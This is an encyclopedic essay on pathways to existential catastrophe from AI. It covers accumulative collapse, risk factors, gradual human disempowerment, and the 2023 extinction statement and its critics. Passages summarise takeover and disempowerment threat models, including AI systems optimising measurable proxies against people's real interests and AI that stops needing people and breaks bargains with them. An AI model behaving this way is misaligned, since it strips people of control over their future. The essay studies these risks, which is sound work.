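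The trial is mainly evidence about the first of the four causes, and only about terrorists without training. The same later analysis estimated that AI made success on the three central tasks together 1.32 times as likely (range 0.69 to 2.35). If AI raised a terrorist group's chance of starting an outbreak by that factor, the invented 4 per cent in the table would become about 5 per cent, or 9 per cent at the top of the range. This assumes that no more groups try than before, which the trial could not test. Trained biologists, such as those in a vaccine laboratory or a state weapons programme, can recognise a model's mistakes and ask it better questions, so AI may help them more than it helped the students in Massachusetts.

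## A collapse built up from many smaller harms

Kasirzadeh thinks AI could also cause an existential catastrophe through many harms that would not be existential on their own, such as disinformation, job losses and attacks on computer networks. Her *accumulative hypothesis* is that these harms gradually make society less able to withstand shocks, until some further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with the *decisive hypothesis*, in which a superintelligent system causes extinction or an irreversible decline through an abrupt, large-scale event. Her main example of such a system is a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

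Kasirzadeh treats Ord as a leading defender of the decisive view. Ord wrote in 2020 that he uses "catastrophe" in its usual sense, to mean "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are bad only in combination. He reasons that an existential catastrophe is by its nature the decisive moment of human history, the point at which humanity failed.

An existential catastrophe doesn't have to be sudden. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord as saying that people might soon all but lock in a climate disaster whose effects come much later, and that he would date the catastrophe to the point of no return. Kasirzadeh also compares her accumulative hypothesis to climate change, because each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. She notes that Ord recognises this about the climate, but says that nobody had made the same point about existential risk from AI. Both therefore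 accept that small harms can add up to a disaster, though Ord would still date it to a single moment.

### How small disturbances become a collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, a way of studying how connected parts affect one another, which researchers also apply to financial shocks and climate tipping points. It divides a collapse into four steps, which a power failure illustrates:

1. A disturbance begins somewhere, as when one power station fails.
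2. Its effects spread through a network, because other stations have to supply the missing electricity.
3. The effects compound. Some of those stations overload and shut down, which puts more strain on the rest.
4. At a threshold, the whole system changes abruptly, and the region goes dark.

AI systems could compound errors when one system's mistake enters the information that others rely on. They could also form feedback loops, in which a mistake returns to the system that made it and grows with each cycle. Near a threshold, even a slight disturbance can trigger a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

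She applies the method to the economy, politics and the military. AI can replace routine office work and enrich people who already have the money to adapt. Government funding and regulation of AI influence what companies develop. Governments can also use AI to watch their citizens. If citizens resist and governments respond with more surveillance, democratic institutions weaken. Military demand for AI affects research priorities and relations between rival states.

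A problem in one of these areas can therefore cause problems in another, which then make the first one worse. For example, a government that feared a rival might relax its rules for AI companies, whose products would then put more people out of work. If those people protested, the government might increase its surveillance.

### The world in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI assistants and connected household devices are everywhere by 2040.

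AI systems produce personalised propaganda and adapt it to people's reactions, and there is so much fabricated material that rational public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals hack internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, first to steal identities and later to attack power grids with networks of hijacked devices. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted mass surveillance that people once associated with dictatorships. Citizens censor themselves because somebody might be watching, and AI systems single some of them out for discriminatory scrutiny.

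Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resist the taxes needed to fund it. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into one bloc led by the United States and another centred on China. Automated trading makes markets unstable.

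Then somebody uses AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, markets crash and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to restore order, and failing AI systems in hospitals and communication networks add to the damage. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

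Most of the causes in this scenario are things that people do with AI. Criminals and propagandists misuse it, governments use it to spy on their citizens, and companies automate faster than workers can retrain. Over a long period, these harms wear down society's ability to absorb shocks. A short period follows in which each failure causes others.

The attack on the power grids is a cause of the collapse in Mackie's sense, but it is only the trigger and is easy to replace. In such a fragile world, a different attack or a severe solar storm might also have set off the collapse, so catching the attackers might only have postponed it.

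| | Paperclip machine | Scenario of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | one superintelligent system with a harmful goal | many AI systems and the people who misuse them or deploy them too fast |
| Mechanism | the system gains resources, which help it gain more, and nothing holds it back | harms in particular areas spread, reinforce one another and weaken society |
| Trigger | no separate trigger | a cyberattack on power grids |
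| Outcome | extinction | global collapse, perhaps irreversible |

### Causes or risk factors?

Ord calls something an *existential risk factor* if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it isn't an existential risk itself. For instance, a war between great powers might not end humanity's future, but it could lead the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop worse weapons. Ord took the idea partly from public health, where researchers classify ill health by disease but also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked.

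Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply this concept to AI that already existed or that developers had a clear path to building. They want to show that AI can increase existential risk even if nobody ever builds a system with human-level general intelligence. They draw a map of the routes by which this might happen:

- Competition over AI could worsen relations between states, which might then use nuclear or biological weapons. It could also encourage developers to neglect safety, and divert money and attention from other dangers.
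- Social media algorithms that promote false or inflammatory posts could make it harder for people to agree on how to deal with a pandemic or climate change.
- Surveillance could help a repressive regime stay in power indefinitely.
- Training large AI models uses energy and so adds to carbon emissions.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude that relations between states deserve the most research, because they affect five of the six sources of existential risk on the map, while surveillance affects only one. They admit that such comparisons are speculative, since the map contains no probabilities. One strong connection could matter more than five weak ones. They also deliberately say little about how AI might reduce these risks, so the map can't show whether AI's overall effect is harmful.

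Most of the harms in the 2040 scenario fit Ord's definition of a risk factor. Distrust makes people less able to respond to a crisis, and insecure devices make an attack on the power grid more likely. But a risk factor normally makes some other threat worse, and that threat is hard to identify here, since a blackout wouldn't end humanity's future if society were healthy. If the collapse results from the harms and the blackout together, it seems more natural to call the harms causes. If instead the regional wars become nuclear and the survivors never recover, nuclear war is the threat, and the earlier harms are risk factors for it.

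The distinction matters when adding up probabilities. Suppose nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, but would have had only a 0.8 per cent chance if AI hadn't worsened relations between states. AI is then responsible for 0.2 percentage points of that 1 per cent. Listing "accumulated harms from AI" as a separate source of risk and adding another 0.2 points to the total would count the same disasters twice. Only collapses not already counted under nuclear war, pandemics or another heading should increase the total.

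### Does the trigger make it decisive after all?

Although it involves no superintelligent system, the attack on the power grids seems to fit the decisive hypothesis quite well, since it is an abrupt, large-scale event that may lead to an unrecoverable decline. Kasirzadeh doesn't discuss this objection directly, but her comparison of the two pathways suggests a reply. A superintelligent system could reach every important part of society and overcome any resistance, so society's condition beforehand would make little difference. The attackers in 2040, however, succeed only because fifteen years of other harms have left society unable to recover from a blackout.

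Accumulative and decisive risks differ, but the same danger can be both. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative hypothesis to the build-up of nuclear weapons, in which each addition slightly increases the danger. In a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses Kasirzadeh's distinction and gives nuclear war as an example of a decisive risk, because a few people control the weapons and could start the war deliberately. Both descriptions are right, since the danger built up over decades but could become a catastrophe within hours.

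On the expected-value definition, the answer depends on how fragile the world had become. Suppose again that a good future is worth 100 and a future after the collapse is worth 2. If the chance of collapse was 20 per cent just before the attack, humanity's prospects were worth 80.4, and the attack destroyed 98 per cent of that value. The attack was then an existential catastrophe in its own right. But if the chance was already 99 per cent, humanity had lost nearly all the value of its prospects before the attack, while society was still functioning. Its prospects were then worth only 2.98, and the attack reduced them by about a third.

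That earlier loss need not have involved any single catastrophe. Seven harms that each destroyed a tenth of the remaining value would together destroy 52 per cent of the original value. If the threshold is a half, the series counts as an existential catastrophe when treated as one long event, but each harm alone falls far below the threshold. Ord's wording seems to exclude such a series unless one of the harms was the point of no return. But humanity would have lost just as much either way, which is a good reason not to require a single decisive event.

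### Would people let it happen?

Kasirzadeh's scenario gives people about fifteen years to respond, and little of what they do helps. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes the harm worse. He expects people who lose their jobs or their independence to organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and more recently unions in creative industries have gone on strike to demand rules on the use of AI. The workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may help them to organise. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries. The European Union's protections for workers, for example, may soften the effects of job losses there, in which case the harms would not build up everywhere at once.

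This is a fair criticism of the scenario, but less so of the hypothesis behind it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and in a footnote she mentions a threshold beyond which counteracting feedback can no longer contain the damage. Her hypothesis requires only that harm can outpace repair. Whether it would depends on how well societies adapt, and we can't learn that from a story in which they fail to.

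Resistance to AI could also make a collapse more likely. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. He thinks some of the worst disruption may come from how people react to AI before it reaches its most advanced form. Strikes and sabotage might force a government to act, but they could also weaken a society already close to collapse.

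### Why wouldn't humanity recover?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's future. She replies that today's world is much more closely connected than any earlier one, so a failure in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. She does need to show that a collapse would be global, which is one of the conditions for an existential collapse given in *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. But a collapse that spreads quickly may not last. COVID-19 reached almost every country within months, and the world economy recovered.

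Kasirzadeh's comparison with a glass doesn't settle this either, because engineers can restart a power grid, while a shattered glass stays broken. A long blackout would also shut down many of the AI systems causing the propaganda, surveillance and unstable markets, so some causes of the collapse would stop once it began. She describes recovery in her scenario as "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse as a serious possibility, which is a weaker claim than the unrecoverable collapse in her hypothesis.

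For the collapse to be existential, something else would have to prevent recovery. The wars might destroy too much, or the survivors might lack the knowledge and easily mined fuels needed to rebuild an industrial society. Without an obstacle like these, the 2040 scenario is a plausible example of a global catastrophic risk but an incomplete example of an existential one. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her view, in which the accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that may not be existential. Most of her recommendations would still make sense under that version.

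A permanent loss might also happen without a collapse. Grey and Segerie include the concentration of power and "enfeeblement", or growing dependence on AI, among their accumulative risks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which cites Kasirzadeh's hypothesis as related work, considers how people could lose their influence while society keeps running.

### How could anyone tell that a threshold was near?

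Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of many small disruptions. She replies that her model's complexity is an advantage, because the model is more realistic than the paperclip story and people can use it to decide what to monitor. She proposes that different bodies watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Researchers could also simulate how the harms interact.

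However, a realistic model isn't much use for prediction until someone can measure its parts, and she accepts that this work still has to be done. She doesn't say where the thresholds lie or which early warning signals would show that one was close. This makes the hypothesis hard to test for now, since ten more years without a collapse could mean either that society is resilient or that it hasn't reached the threshold yet.

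Vredenburgh models accumulative risk on financial crises. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could usually borrow from another, so individual failures didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed sound until reserves were too low. This is a problem for Cappelen and colleagues' suggestion that a bad accident might persuade people to ban dangerous AI. If society absorbs every accident until it reaches the threshold, the first accident bad enough to change people's minds may also cause the collapse.

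After the financial crisis of 2008, central banks made more use of stress tests, which calculate whether a bank would still have enough capital and cash after a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests that researchers develop similar ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. This seems the most promising answer to the problem, because a stress test can reveal weakness before anything has gone wrong. A stress test would be much harder to design for a society than for a bank, since there is no agreed measure of trust or political stability comparable to a bank's cash. A practical substitute might be to track how long hospitals and power companies take to recover from cyberattacks of similar size. Steadily longer recovery times would be a reason to worry.

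Even good measurements might not lead anyone to act. Suppose a thousand decisions to deploy AI each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Each decision looks worth taking if the benefits are large, but together they carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that one shouldn't choose a policy with a significant chance of very serious harm, forbids the whole series of decisions but may permit each one on its own. She adds that the same problem arises with decisive risks, since each slightly more advanced system may add only a little to the chance of a takeover.

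### Present harms and extinction

Researchers who study AI's present harms and those who worry about extinction often treat their concerns as separate, and sometimes as rivals. Kasirzadeh argues that her hypothesis can reconcile them, because present harms could lead to the catastrophe that the second group fears. She proposes combining central, international control of the most advanced AI with monitoring of harms across many sectors. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe their map as a bridge between the two fields.

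The hypothesis shows that the two concerns are compatible and identifies work both groups could support. Making power grids and household devices more secure would protect people today and remove one route to the collapse of 2040. The groups could also share methods. Kasirzadeh notes that research on making AI systems interpretable began with concerns about social harms and now also serves people who worry about existential risk.

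But agreeing that present harms could lead to extinction doesn't settle how much each of them matters. Many people who work on discrimination by AI systems think it is wrong whether or not it endangers civilisation. If its importance depended on how much it contributed to a collapse, it would probably rank below the security of power stations. Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications, and discrimination plays only a small part in her scenario. A researcher who studies biased medical software may reasonably feel that this reconciliation leaves out her work.

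People who worry mainly about a takeover by misaligned AI have a different reason to hesitate. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but that isn't evidence that the two are equally likely. Someone who expects a dangerously capable system within ten years could accept that the 2040 scenario is possible and still want to spend nearly all available money on alignment.

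## A gradual loss of human influence without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society even as it keeps functioning and most of them get richer. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because these systems could not function without human participation. A government funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content even if its leaders don't care about them. People also have direct means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI takes over the work and thinking that people now do.

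In this account, competition pushes organisations to replace people with AI, because those that keep people in jobs AI can do better fall behind. This replacement leaves people permanently disempowered. No AI system has to seek power, and nobody has to intend the result. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly describes companies handing management to AI "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority", but because refusing would put them at an immediate disadvantage.

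### The economy, the state and culture

Companies pay people because they need their labour, and wages give people a say in what companies produce. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and their part in business decisions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people's share of economic power shrinks, though they may still grow richer. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is enormously wealthy. Chin describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to survive.

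Labour's share of income can fall while wages rise. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official figures showing that this share fell in the United States from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, so it has been less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Today's language models can't explain the fall, because they came later. The paper estimates that further automation would lower the share again and increase inequality, but raise the average wage. That would be a mild case of relative disempowerment, and many workers might welcome it. However, an estimate based on ordinary automation may be a poor guide to the effects of machines that can do every job.

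States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a government that ignores them risks strikes and revolts. If AI did this work, the government would need its citizens less and have less reason to fear them. Politicians might still officially make decisions while relying on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws.

*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the tokens (small units of data) that AI models process, compares this with states that depend on oil revenue. Such states earn little from their citizens' work and so have less reason to look after them. The paper claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of the last two. Many Saudis live comfortably but can't vote their government out, so their country is a better example of relative than absolute disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil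 and has remained one, though it still needs its people's work. Norway's history gives some support to the paper's advice to pass the tax early, before governments lose their reasons to care for their citizens.

Until now, people have created and passed on nearly all culture, and a belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children would tend to die out with them. If AI systems produced most stories, arguments and companionship, ideas that harm people could spread without that check. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point for disempowerment, because it is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already made politics more extreme and changed election results. But the work it cites for this dates from 2014, so it cannot settle what has happened since.

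### How one loss could lead to another

Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying and media, which may persuade voters that human workers and officials are an expensive nuisance. A government that accepts this will loosen its rules, and companies will then automate faster. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which nobody intervenes because governments rush from one visible emergency to the next and neglect the slow loss of human influence. Elections continue in this scenario, but officials choose between options that AI systems produce in ways people can't follow.

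The process could start before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world language model use, predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If the humans on a team defer to the AI so much that their work no longer reflects their own values, and the team is faster than people working without AI, its work may displace theirs.

The researcher Tom Davidson asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) why the three systems would drag one another down. He argues that they serve people fairly well at the start, so they might equally hold one another up. For instance, people with money could pay for culture that suits them, and then vote for a government that protects their money. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied online that the feedback could easily be downward instead, especially if people came to believe that handing power to AI quickly was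 good. A downward spiral is therefore possible, but nobody has measured which direction is more likely.

Strikes, boycotts and mass disobedience work because somebody needs the people who take part. Once nobody needs them, people lose these ways of regaining influence, and by then they may also depend on AI for food, electricity and defence. This is the main reason to think the loss could become irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. People may keep the right to make decisions, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone arguing that the loss would be irreversible has to show that none of these would still offer a realistic way back.

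*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a bargaining model to examine the hope that AI will continue to need people. In the model, people have influence over the AI because they supply labour and chips and can harm its interests. Both sides may gain from cooperating today, but a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep the same terms once it is stronger. The weaker side may therefore prefer to act while it still can. There is no conflict if the AI is perfectly aligned with human preferences. Because the model treats AI as a party with its own interests, it is more relevant to a struggle over power than to a loss of influence that nobody intends.

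### Two earlier versions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019) and called it "going out with a whimper". AI is much better at achieving goals that people can measure quickly than goals they can't. It is easier to reduce the number of crimes people report than to prevent crime, and easier to increase people's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Police forces might therefore learn to suppress complaints, and advisers might make investors believe that their money is changing the world when it isn't.

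At first people would notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for people to correct without AI, and that AI would also pursue something measurable. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and any state that slowed down would fall behind. The second half of his essay, on influence-seeking AI systems and a sudden breakdown, describes something closer to a takeover.

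Andrew Critch put more weight on competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, and those that don't lose business. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another and form a self-sufficient "production web". Workers leave with generous retirement packages. Regulators can't show harm because goods are plentiful and cheap, and even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and everyone dies.

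Critch then retells the story twice with the same ending, first with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that keep up with the new companies instead of being left out. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there no matter who leads, even if one of them briefly wanders off. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might accomplish little, because another company would take its place. He therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as improving the individual systems.

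A recent economic model shows how competition can produce a result that none of the competitors wants. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a company that replaces a worker saves money, but the worker then has less to spend on the products of every company in the market. If the saving is s, the lost spending is ℓ and there are N companies, the company gains s − ℓ/N, while the companies as a group gain only s − ℓ. (Both amounts leave out the cost of automating, which rises as companies automate more.)

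Suppose ten companies share a market equally, and replacing one worker saves a company $20,000 a year but reduces spending across the market by $30,000. A company that replaces one worker loses $3,000 in sales and comes out $17,000 ahead. If all ten do the same, each saves $20,000 but loses $30,000, so all of them are worse off. A single company serving the whole market would bear the entire loss, so it would keep its worker. This supports Critch's claim that competition can be the cause. But the companies in the model still need human customers, which gives them a shared reason to agree on a limit. That reason would disappear in the production web, which would eventually sell mainly to itself.

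### Is comfortable powerlessness an existential catastrophe?

Critch's story ends in extinction, which is an existential catastrophe by any usual definition. Relative disempowerment is harder to judge, because people might live long, healthy and prosperous lives for ever while AI systems make every important decision and nobody can change this. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. Others use "disempowerment" for something worse. In the online discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung explained that by it he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction.

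If an existential catastrophe has to involve extinction, this future is not one, since nobody has died out.

It is less clear whether this outcome counts as an existential catastrophe under definitions based on humanity's potential. Ord ties potential to humanity's choices, so people whose choices make no difference have no potential, even if the machines treat them very well. But he would count the AI systems as part of humanity if they were moral agents, in which case humanity would still control its future, even though *Homo sapiens* would not. On Bostrom's definition, machines might fulfil our potential if they used the galaxy's resources well, but would leave us with a flawed realization of it if they wasted them.

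The expected-value definition lets us put rough numbers on this. Suppose, as before, that extinction is worth 0 and today's prospects are worth 100, and that people have no real chance of regaining control. If the machines keep people comfortable on Earth but do nothing worthwhile with everything else they control, someone who adds up welfare might value that future at 5. That is a loss of 95 per cent, which makes it an existential catastrophe whether the threshold is 50 or 90 per cent. If the machines instead create vast numbers of flourishing beings, the same person might value the future at 90 or more, and the loss of at most 10 per cent would be far below either threshold.

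Someone who thinks most of the value lies in people governing themselves would disagree about the second future. If self-government accounted for 60 of the 100 points, losing it would be an existential catastrophe at the lower threshold, which the table uses, however happy everyone was. At the higher threshold, it would be one only if much else went wrong too.

| What matters most | Machines waste everything else | Machines create flourishing lives |
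|---|---|---|
| That no human being is badly off | not existential | not existential |
| The total welfare of all conscious beings | existential | not existential |
| That people govern themselves | existential | existential |

Davidson objects to treating the loss of control as bad in itself. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might handle hard problems much better, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. This is a good argument against assuming that every transfer of power is a disaster. It is less persuasive when the transfer is permanent, because people who later found that the AI had been wrong about something important couldn't correct it.

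### Would people keep their money and their votes?

Davidson doubts that people would lose economic power. Human labour might become worthless, but people would still own the companies, the land and the machines, so all the income would go to human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between them might push those wages down to their running costs, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income heavily. He accepts that a few people would own most of the wealth, which would concentrate power but keep it in human hands.

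Kulveit replied that ownership, taxes and benefits all depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson pointed out that this is already true. Another defender of the paper answered that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. The same person noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in 2025, so many people might miss the main source of new wealth. A reader responded that such restrictions would apply at least as much to AI systems. That seems right, and it suggests the money would go to a small group of well-placed people, as Davidson expects.

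People could similarly keep the right to vote but lose the influence it gives them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of company for AI agents and considers the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment. It answers that the protection against this is largely political, since people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But Kulveit questions whether formal power will continue to give people real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he no longer has any say in how much they collect or how the government spends the money.

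A reader objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. If so, the example supports the fear of a violent takeover more than the fear of a gradual loss of influence. The reader added that persuasion may have helped, because most of the best writers were commoners and aristocrats read them. Louis XVI's court tolerated Voltaire because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI could make witty writing much easier to produce, so groups that defended human interests might produce equally engaging material with 1 per cent of the resources.

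Davidson also expects people to reward culture that is good for them, as long as they still have the money to pay for it. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want. He points out that anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, can influence some of the richest people in the world.

### Would AI systems defend the people they serve?

If everyone had a truthful and capable AI adviser, people would presumably learn that they were losing control. Davidson thinks this would matter most for the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. He can't see why they would let competition strip them of power when their own advisers were warning them. They would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and AI could help them reach agreements. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is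 about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Kulveit thinks this misunderstands who controls institutions. The people nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serve it more than they direct it, and he expects an institution's AI systems to be aligned with the institution. If a government's systems served the state as a whole, officials might end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals.

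His critics give several reasons why good advice might not be enough:

- leaders already ignore good advisers and appoint bad ones;
- some might knowingly accept a bargain that leaves them rich for a century and their AI in charge afterwards;
- rivals may agree that cooperation would help them all but not on how to divide the benefits;
- truthful, well-aligned systems may cost more or perform worse, so companies that use them could lose to companies that don't.

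The last reason changes the argument, because the systems in use would then be misaligned even though somebody knew how to align them. Davidson finds this version more plausible. He describes a world where AI systems don't seek power but only partly serve people's interests, and people have to use them anyway to compete. Gradual disempowerment would then be more a way for mild misalignment to do great damage than an alternative to misalignment. As one reader pointed out, even very bad governments have mostly not starved or killed a large part of their population, perhaps because they needed it. A somewhat misaligned AI would be more dangerous if it didn't need people.

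A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* found it hard to tell exactly where the two sides disagree. Critics may doubt that everyone would get an AI that faithfully represents them, which is a question about who controls and pays for the technology. Or they may think that people would lose influence even if everyone had such an AI. This second claim is more distinctive but has less evidence behind it, because it requires people to lose influence to competition even when they understand what is happening and have capable help.

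### Would people act in time?

A gradual process gives people time to study it and respond, which a sudden takeover might not. Davidson therefore suggests leaving most of the work on this problem until it is better understood, when powerful AI could help solve it. Waiting is reasonable if people can still act once they understand the danger. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the evidence will become clear only as people lose the means to act on it.

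Jedlička objects that people hardly resist in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, the same complaint he makes about Kasirzadeh. He adds that people respond to what they believe is happening, as when customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A widespread belief that AI will soon make people powerless could therefore provoke resistance long before it was true. One possible reply, drawn from the cultural part of Kulveit's argument, is that AI might also influence what people believe about their situation. But that influence would have to be strong early, while people still had jobs and votes to defend.

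Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI through regulation and taxes, and studying how to align whole societies as well as individual AI systems. Chin also thinks much of the work lies outside the technology, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their needs. Labour's share of income would be an obvious number to track, but making it a government target could lead to the problem Christiano describes, where AI might find ways to raise the number without giving anyone more control.

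## The 2023 statement on extinction and the dispute over framing

Extinction is easier to explain than how people could gradually lose their influence. The best-known public warning about AI, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, is one sentence long and names no other outcome from AI. Its signatories say that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

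The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), from the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety, lists three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, among the signatories: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Other signatories include scholars who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

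The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. They explain in a preamble that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they wanted worried experts to know how many others shared their view. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* also expresses the hope of bringing the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people accept as fit for public debate.

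A short statement also lets people sign for different reasons. Kasirzadeh signed it, although her work emphasises that AI could cause a catastrophe through many smaller harms. A signature therefore doesn't show whether someone expects a takeover, an engineered virus or a collapse.

### What the sentence covers

The statement names an outcome but no cause or mechanism. "Extinction from AI" could begin with terrorists, a careless laboratory or a misaligned system. The statement also gives no probability or date, so its signatories agreed only that the chance of extinction is large enough to deserve attention.

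The statement compares the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority, but the press release's headline goes further and describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". These claims differ because someone could want governments to take two dangers equally seriously while thinking one much less likely. The comparison also puts extinction beside two dangers that humanity would probably survive, if the RAND team is right about nuclear war and ÓhÉigeartaigh is right about natural pandemics.

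Strictly, "extinction" excludes a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a comfortable future in which people have no influence. Bostrom and Ord would count at least some of these as existential catastrophes. Someone who feared only these outcomes might still sign the statement, even though it doesn't cover them.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the day after the statement, asks why the signatories singled out extinction and did not mention climate change. It also argues that a global priority has to be urgent, and that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

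This is a fair challenge to the company heads, who kept building more capable systems. They could answer that a rival would take their place if they stopped alone, but that is also a reason to seek an agreement. The challenge is weaker against the other signatories. A distant danger can still be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time.

### The charge of distraction

About a month after the statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial whose title sums up the most common objection: *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial gives two reasons. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that a narrow group of executives and technologists comes to dominate the discussion, and other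 communities are left out.

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender list the harms they think deserve the attention, including wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender told the BBC that companies point to future dangers to draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that forecasts become less useful the further ahead they extend, so debate should focus on problems people can already see.

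The objection assumes that talk of existential risk increases enthusiasm and investment, and that this draws effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both claims. It suggests a simpler explanation for the first, that ChatGPT made people more interested in AI, and this interest led both to investment and to worry about where the technology was heading. It doubts the second because companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

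That concern may not help everyone Hanna and Bender have in mind. A company has a commercial reason to stop its chatbot insulting customers, but less reason to worry about a wrongful arrest that never makes the news. This reply also doesn't answer Nature's point about who gets to speak, since company heads were prominent among the signatories, whatever their motives.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the editorial ignores a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals on the space shuttle Challenger. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

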